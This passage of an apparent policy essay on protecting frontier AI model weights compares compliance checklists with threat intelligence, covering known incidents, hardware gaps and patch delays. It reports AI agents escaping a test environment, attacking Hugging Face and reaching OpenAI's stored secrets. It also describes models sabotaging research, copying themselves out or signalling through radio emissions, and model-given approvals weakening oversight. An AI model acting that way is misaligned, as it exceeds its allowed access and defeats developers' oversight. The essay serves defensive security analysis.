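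| Copying of Claude, made public in 2026 | Answers from 16 million exchanges | About 24,000 fraudulent accounts | Account management, but too general | Yes: ATLAS lists the method | Knowledge |
| Axios and OpenAI, March 2026 | A process with access to a signing certificate | Hijacked software package | Configuration settings; supply chain controls | In general, but not this package | Listed control |
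| Anthropic's contractors, 2026 | Use of unreleased and restricted models | Access key obtained through a flaw | Authenticator management; system inventory | Hardly | Listed control |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Hugging Face's systems; OpenAI's grading code | Escape from a test environment | Boundary protection, but not written for this | No | Neither |
| Recorder at OpenAI, September 2026 | Possibly conversations; no known leak | Entry to a room without permission | Physical access control | In general: Saudi officials had allegedly recruited Twitter staff | Listed control |
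| False applicants at Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing known | Job applications | Personnel screening, which a stolen identity can pass | Yes: official warnings since 2022 | Knowledge |

In four cases a listed control failed, in two the defence needed knowledge of the attacker, one was not foreseen under either approach, and one cannot be classified. Two of these judgements could reasonably be different. If a proper boundary would have held the agents, that case belongs in the first group, which would then have five. If the sweep that found the recorder matters more than the door that failed, that case moves from the first group to the second, leaving three in each.

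The count also understates how much the two approaches overlap. In three of the four failures of listed controls, public knowledge of attackers supported the same controls in general terms. That knowledge would have added little to the list of safeguards, but it could have helped Google or OpenAI decide which ones to test first.

The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes another case at Google and other companies, in which three engineers allegedly moved confidential data to unauthorised locations, including Iran. If the charges are right, the case probably belongs in the first group.

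### The cases that nobody hears about

Eight incidents are too few for precise conclusions. Even if the seven cases with a clear result were a random sample, the true share of incidents involving the failure of a listed control could be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. They are not, because an incident becomes public only if someone notices it and someone chooses or is required to disclose it.

Clumsy thieves are easier to notice, and they are also the ones ordinary controls would stop. If AI developers suffered ten clumsy thefts and ten skilful ones, and the public learned of half the clumsy thefts but only one in twenty of the skilful ones, then on average about ten of every eleven known cases would be clumsy. The public record could look much the same whether states had stolen no weights or several sets.

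Disclosure is also selective. OpenAI announced the recorder, which its own staff had found and its own models had helped trace. It did not announce the forum intrusion, which a newspaper revealed more than a year later. Anthropic mentioned false applicants in a filing, where investors could sue it for omitting a known risk. It disclosed the copying of Claude in a post that supported its case for export controls. Prosecutors disclosed Google's loss in an indictment. The companies and prosecutors each had a reason to disclose what they did, and the table would omit any incident that nobody had a reason to disclose.

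The new reporting rules would not fill all of these gaps. If the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's forum happened today, California's law would probably not require the company to report it, because the hacker took no weights and caused no death or injury.

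## Where the comparison breaks down for AI infrastructure

Most of the evidence on both approaches comes from banks and hospitals. These organizations have thousands of recorded breaches to learn from, can buy the protection they need, and are attacked mostly by criminals or their own staff. A frontier AI developer also has to protect model weights, which few people are known to have stolen. It holds them on chips that still lack some protections, in a network where AI models do some of the work. It has to react faster than the hospitals studied between 2005 and 2013 did, and governments have the best information about its most dangerous attackers.

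### No confirmed theft to learn from

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an intruder stealing frontier weights from a developer's own systems. In the two leaks that RAND counted, the developers had shared their models, Meta with outside researchers and Mistral with early customers, before someone put the files online.

The most detailed official account of foreign copying is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It describes only the copying of models' answers, but that doesn't rule out theft of weights, which agencies might keep secret if they knew of it.

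The copying campaigns may help explain why no theft of weights is on record, because a company that can train on a model's answers has less reason to risk a break-in. The agencies advise developers to detect the copying and subtly alter their models' answers to make it less useful. If that works, stealing weights will become more attractive by comparison, and the lack of known thefts so far will be a poor guide to future risk.

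The differences between AI infrastructure and other industries' systems weaken threat intelligence in particular, because a ranking of attack methods from those industries is a better guide to how a theft of model weights would begin than to how it would end. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, spent more than 500,000 hours investigating intrusions in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attackers got in through software exploits in 32% of them and through phone calls that deceived staff in 11%. Someone after model weights could get in the same ways. But most of those victims had no terabyte-sized model on a capped connection, so their cases are little help in predicting how a thief would get one out.

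Records from other industries can still help a developer set a control. Kutscher reports that spies went undetected for a median of 122 days, and that intrusions using the BRICKSTORM malware lasted nearly 400. At 1 megabit per second, the cap in the earlier example, a thief could take 1.3 terabytes in 122 days. A cap of about 0.23 megabits per second would make the theft of a one-terabyte model take 400 days. Planning for 400 days is safer, because half of the spies stayed longer than the median and the figures exclude those who were never caught.

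The missing record matters less for checklists, because their writers can derive some controls from the asset itself, as with the bandwidth cap. But checklists also include practices from other industries, where many companies keep logs for 90 days. A developer with that policy could pass an audit and still have no record of how a spy got in 400 days earlier. Requiring developers to keep logs longer would easily fix this.

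### Protections that developers cannot yet buy

Frontier developers cannot yet buy an accelerator that fully protects weights from the computer it sits in, called the host, whereas a hospital can buy the encryption it lacks. Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but the accelerator has to decrypt them to calculate with them. The host sends the accelerator its work and can normally read its memory, so an intruder who controls the host can copy the decrypted weights.

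Confidential computing is meant to prevent this:

1. The weights arrive at the accelerator encrypted.
2. The accelerator uses a secret key, built in during manufacture, to prove that it is genuine and running approved code. This proof is called attestation.
3. A separate server checks the proof and releases the decryption key to that accelerator alone.
4. The accelerator shuts the host out of its memory, decrypts the weights and does the calculation.
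5. It encrypts anything confidential before letting the host back in.

In their SL5 draft of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues identify gaps in current products. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. The accelerator should control both functions itself. Current products also do not stop an intruder from combining approved operations in harmful ways. For example, an operation that moves numbers within memory and another that sends out results could together send out the weights.

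Commercial vendors also exclude physical attacks from their threat models. That is reasonable for a bank that rents cloud servers and trusts the guards at the data centre, but a state that wants an AI developer's model weights might bribe a technician there. If a standard only requires "confidential computing", a developer could pass the audit with a product whose vendor doesn't claim to stop the attacker the standard is meant to address.

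There are two possible ways to stop harmful combinations. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, makes the accelerator check the order of its tasks and does not rely on the host's processor. Developers could also merge small operations into larger ones and verify each larger operation as a whole, which needs no help from chip makers but makes the developers' engineering harder. New hardware protections take years because chip makers must include them before a design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

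There was some progress in September 2026, when the company OPAQUE released an open standard for weights that leave the developer's servers, for example because a customer wants to run the model itself. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves it meets the developer's conditions. OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on AMD and Intel servers and on an Nvidia H100, which is from the generation before Blackwell (Pogorelec, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026).

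The 91 checks in the public test suite use made-up evidence and skip the accelerator's cryptographic verification, so a company could truthfully report passing all of them without testing a chip. The standard also provides no way to detect whether an attacker has extracted a chip's secret key, because a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as a real one. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips, so the developer still needs a guarded building.

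Developers cannot buy reliable screening of training data either, though the SL5 draft requires it. Human reviewers see only what the detection software flags or fails to process, so a well-disguised file may never reach them. They may also have far too much to read. If a developer collects 10 billion documents and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, one person would need about 80 working years to review those 10 million documents at one minute each. The draft lets developers review a sample instead. More usefully, it tells them to record which detector version checked each file, so that they can rescan the data when detectors improve.

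These gaps mainly weaken compliance checklists, because a checklist can require a product that does not exist. An auditor then has to accept the best available substitute, and the certificate may look the same as if the substitute worked. Threat intelligence cannot close the gaps either, but it can help a developer decide which one to guard most closely.

### Models that work inside the network

At a frontier developer, AI models write code, run experiments and use internal systems. They may act against instructions because an outsider has manipulated them or because training gave them unintended tendencies. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the developer's systems as a distinct kind of insider threat. This threat is no longer hypothetical. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports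 that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

Many controls on insiders are designed for people. Employers check criminal records, ask about foreign contacts, and have staff sign agreements that a court can enforce. A model acting as an insider has no criminal record or bank account to check, and a court cannot send it to prison.

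Two-person approval becomes weaker if models give the approvals. If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% will get past both. But two copies of the same model probably make the same mistakes, so nearly 10% might get past both. A standard that requires two approvals should therefore specify whether a model may give one of them, and whether both may come from the same model.

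Threat intelligence also works poorly when the threat is the model itself. Analysts can track a hacking group for years because its members keep their habits, but a developer may replace its main model several times a year, and the new one may have abilities and habits the old one lacked. In May 2026, *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a list of open security problems, still included mapping the steps a model might take to copy itself out of a company protected at SL3 or SL4.

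Unlike an employer investigating its staff, a developer can put a model through the same simulated situation thousands of times, change one detail, and record every command. This could teach developers much more about the model as a possible attacker than they will ever learn about a foreign spy, although a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

Both approaches therefore need new material, although technical safeguards such as the bandwidth cap work against models as well as people. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest, speculatively, that an advanced model might send hidden signals by varying its hardware's radio emissions. The shielded racks in their draft would block these signals, but personnel checks would not.

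### Days to attack, months to repair

Attackers start exploiting newly published software flaws long before most companies have fixed them. In the third quarter of 2026, the security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers had begun to exploit. Exploitation began three days after disclosure on average, and 34 of the flaws could be exploited without a login or any action by a user (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026).

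Repairs are much slower. The credit rating company Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to use (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Public warnings have become faster but may still come after the first attacks. The median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5, according to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026).

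| Event | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers start using a serious flaw after its disclosure | 3 days (average) | Pogorelec |
| CISA lists an exploited flaw after its publication | 5 days (median) | Rapid7 |
| Organisations fix a flaw known to be exploited | 87 days (median) | Poireault |
| An auditor returns for a yearly audit | 365 days | – |

These figures cover different flaws and periods, so the differences between them are approximate. The 87-day figure uses data from February 2026, and companies may have sped up since.

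Some attacks begin before a fix exists. Google's researchers found that the average time from a fix to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative average can still include attacks that come after a fix. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its fix and another 16 days after, the average is −7 days.

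At these speeds, attackers can exploit a flaw before a compliance standard requires a fix. Suppose a standard gives a developer 14 days to install serious updates. Rapid7's figures show that 71% of the flaws attackers exploit come under attack within a week, so the developer could meet the deadline and pass its audit even though attackers were already using at least that share. Markovic reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) that Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026. At that rate, attackers will start using more than 200 others between one yearly audit and the next.

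Attackers had exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so threat intelligence can help a team fix those first. But no one can confirm that a flaw is being exploited until someone has been attacked. Attackers also used an average of 11 zero-days a month, which suggests that roughly 60% of the 141 exploited flaws were zero-days. These are too new for updates or lists of known flaws to stop the first attacks.

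Sources disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast flaws are found and exploited. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to study updates and work out how to exploit the flaws they fix. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw, and attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure.

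Rapid7's head of intelligence, Christiaan Beek, replies that AI has greatly increased the discovery of flaws but not the number of attacks. Only 8% of the threat reports his company tracked described attackers using AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck study that found attackers had exploited 1% of the flaws discovered with AI. That is about four times Google's rate for all flaws, though the two companies may count differently. Most of the fall from 63 days also happened by 2024, before today's strongest models existed, so AI can explain only part of the trend.

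AI developers are more exposed than banks in one respect, because they depend on young software. Markovic reports that researchers disclosed more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related programs in the first eight months of 2026. Of these, 212 were in software that runs models and answers requests, such as vLLM and Ollama. Nearly a quarter of the 212 either allowed connections without a login or let an attacker make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Such flaws can let an intruder past the outer firewall.

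Unlike banks, AI developers can use their own unreleased models to search their systems for flaws. Poireault reports a UK AI Security Institute estimate that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. A developer that fixes the flaws its models find within that time will be ahead of attackers who rely on downloadable models, though not necessarily ahead of states.

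### What governments know and may share

AI developers depend on governments for intelligence about foreign spies more than most hospitals do, and some of what reaches them is specific enough for a security team to act on. The September advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI names the companies involved and the models they copied, and describes "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide where requests come from. It recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they are allowed, and comparing customer activity across AI companies and cloud providers.

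The advisory also came late. Anthropic had publicly accused three of the six companies in February, and the agencies date the first campaigns to 2024. The agencies marked the document for unrestricted sharing, so the accused companies can read its detection advice. Developers may receive more sensitive warnings privately, but outsiders cannot tell how many or how useful they are.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations published a letter asking governments to strengthen channels for sharing intelligence that companies can act on. The signatories made no specific commitments of their own (Sabin, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, 2026). Better channels would not be enough by themselves. If only a few people at a developer have clearance to read a warning, they may have to tell a research team to stop a training run without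 saying why. At Greenback, some managers dismissed warnings as speculation even when the security team could explain them.

Governments also have the strongest means of vetting staff. An American company normally needs a government sponsor to obtain security clearances for its employees, often through a classified contract. The questionnaire in the SL5 draft is a weaker substitute, and Thiergart and colleagues say adequate vetting may require classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new laws.

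Hiring former officials only partly makes up for this. According to Constantin, OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, but the FBI's databases stay with the government.

State law restricts monitoring as well. The draft calls for staff in sensitive jobs to report foreign contacts and travel, and for close monitoring of how those in the highest tier use protected systems. It leaves open whether this is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois. Illinois requires consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans. California regulates background reports and gives workers rights over their personal data. It also voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, which limits what a developer can demand of staff who leave. California's rules affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have their headquarters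 in San Francisco. The draft also has no settled way to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard.

Private developers also cannot use the encryption devices that the NSA certifies for secret information or the Trusted Foundry programme for secure chip supply, which are open only to the government and its contractors. They have to use commercial devices, and Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether these are strong enough to resist the most capable states.

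Developers' limited access to what governments know weakens threat-intelligence-driven security most, because it leaves them least sure about the attackers they most need to understand. It also weakens compliance checks on staff. An auditor can confirm that every engineer filled in a screening questionnaire, but the auditor and the developer may both be unable to find out whether a foreign intelligence service is paying one of those engineers.

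### The case for ordinary practice

Some security specialists would say these differences distract developers from more common problems. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) finds that incorrect settings or gaps in security coverage materially enabled more than 90% of the incidents it examined. Kutscher likewise says the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 came from basic human and organisational failures, not AI. Any good checklist covers most of these failures, and a developer can fix many of them without new chips or secret briefings.

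Both companies have a commercial interest in this finding because they sell help with such problems, but the simulated attacks on banks and several of the known incidents at AI developers support the same conclusion. However, the figures do not show that ordinary precautions would have stopped 90% of the intrusions, because a wrong setting can make an attack easier even if the attacker could have got in without it.

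The share of incidents that precautions prevent also differs from the share of risk they remove when some incidents do far more damage than others. Suppose an AI developer faces 100 intrusions, of which 95 are ordinary and cause 1 unit of loss each, and five are targeted thefts of weights that cause 100 units each. Precautions that stop only the ordinary intrusions prevent 95% of incidents but just 16% of the loss. If they also stop two of the five thefts, they prevent about half of the loss.

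The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often a weight thief would need an ordinary security mistake to succeed. In recent British incidents, state-backed attackers mostly used known flaws, but perhaps only because those were enough. As a developer closes ordinary gaps, more of its remaining risk will come from zero-days, physical attacks, bribed staff and its own models.
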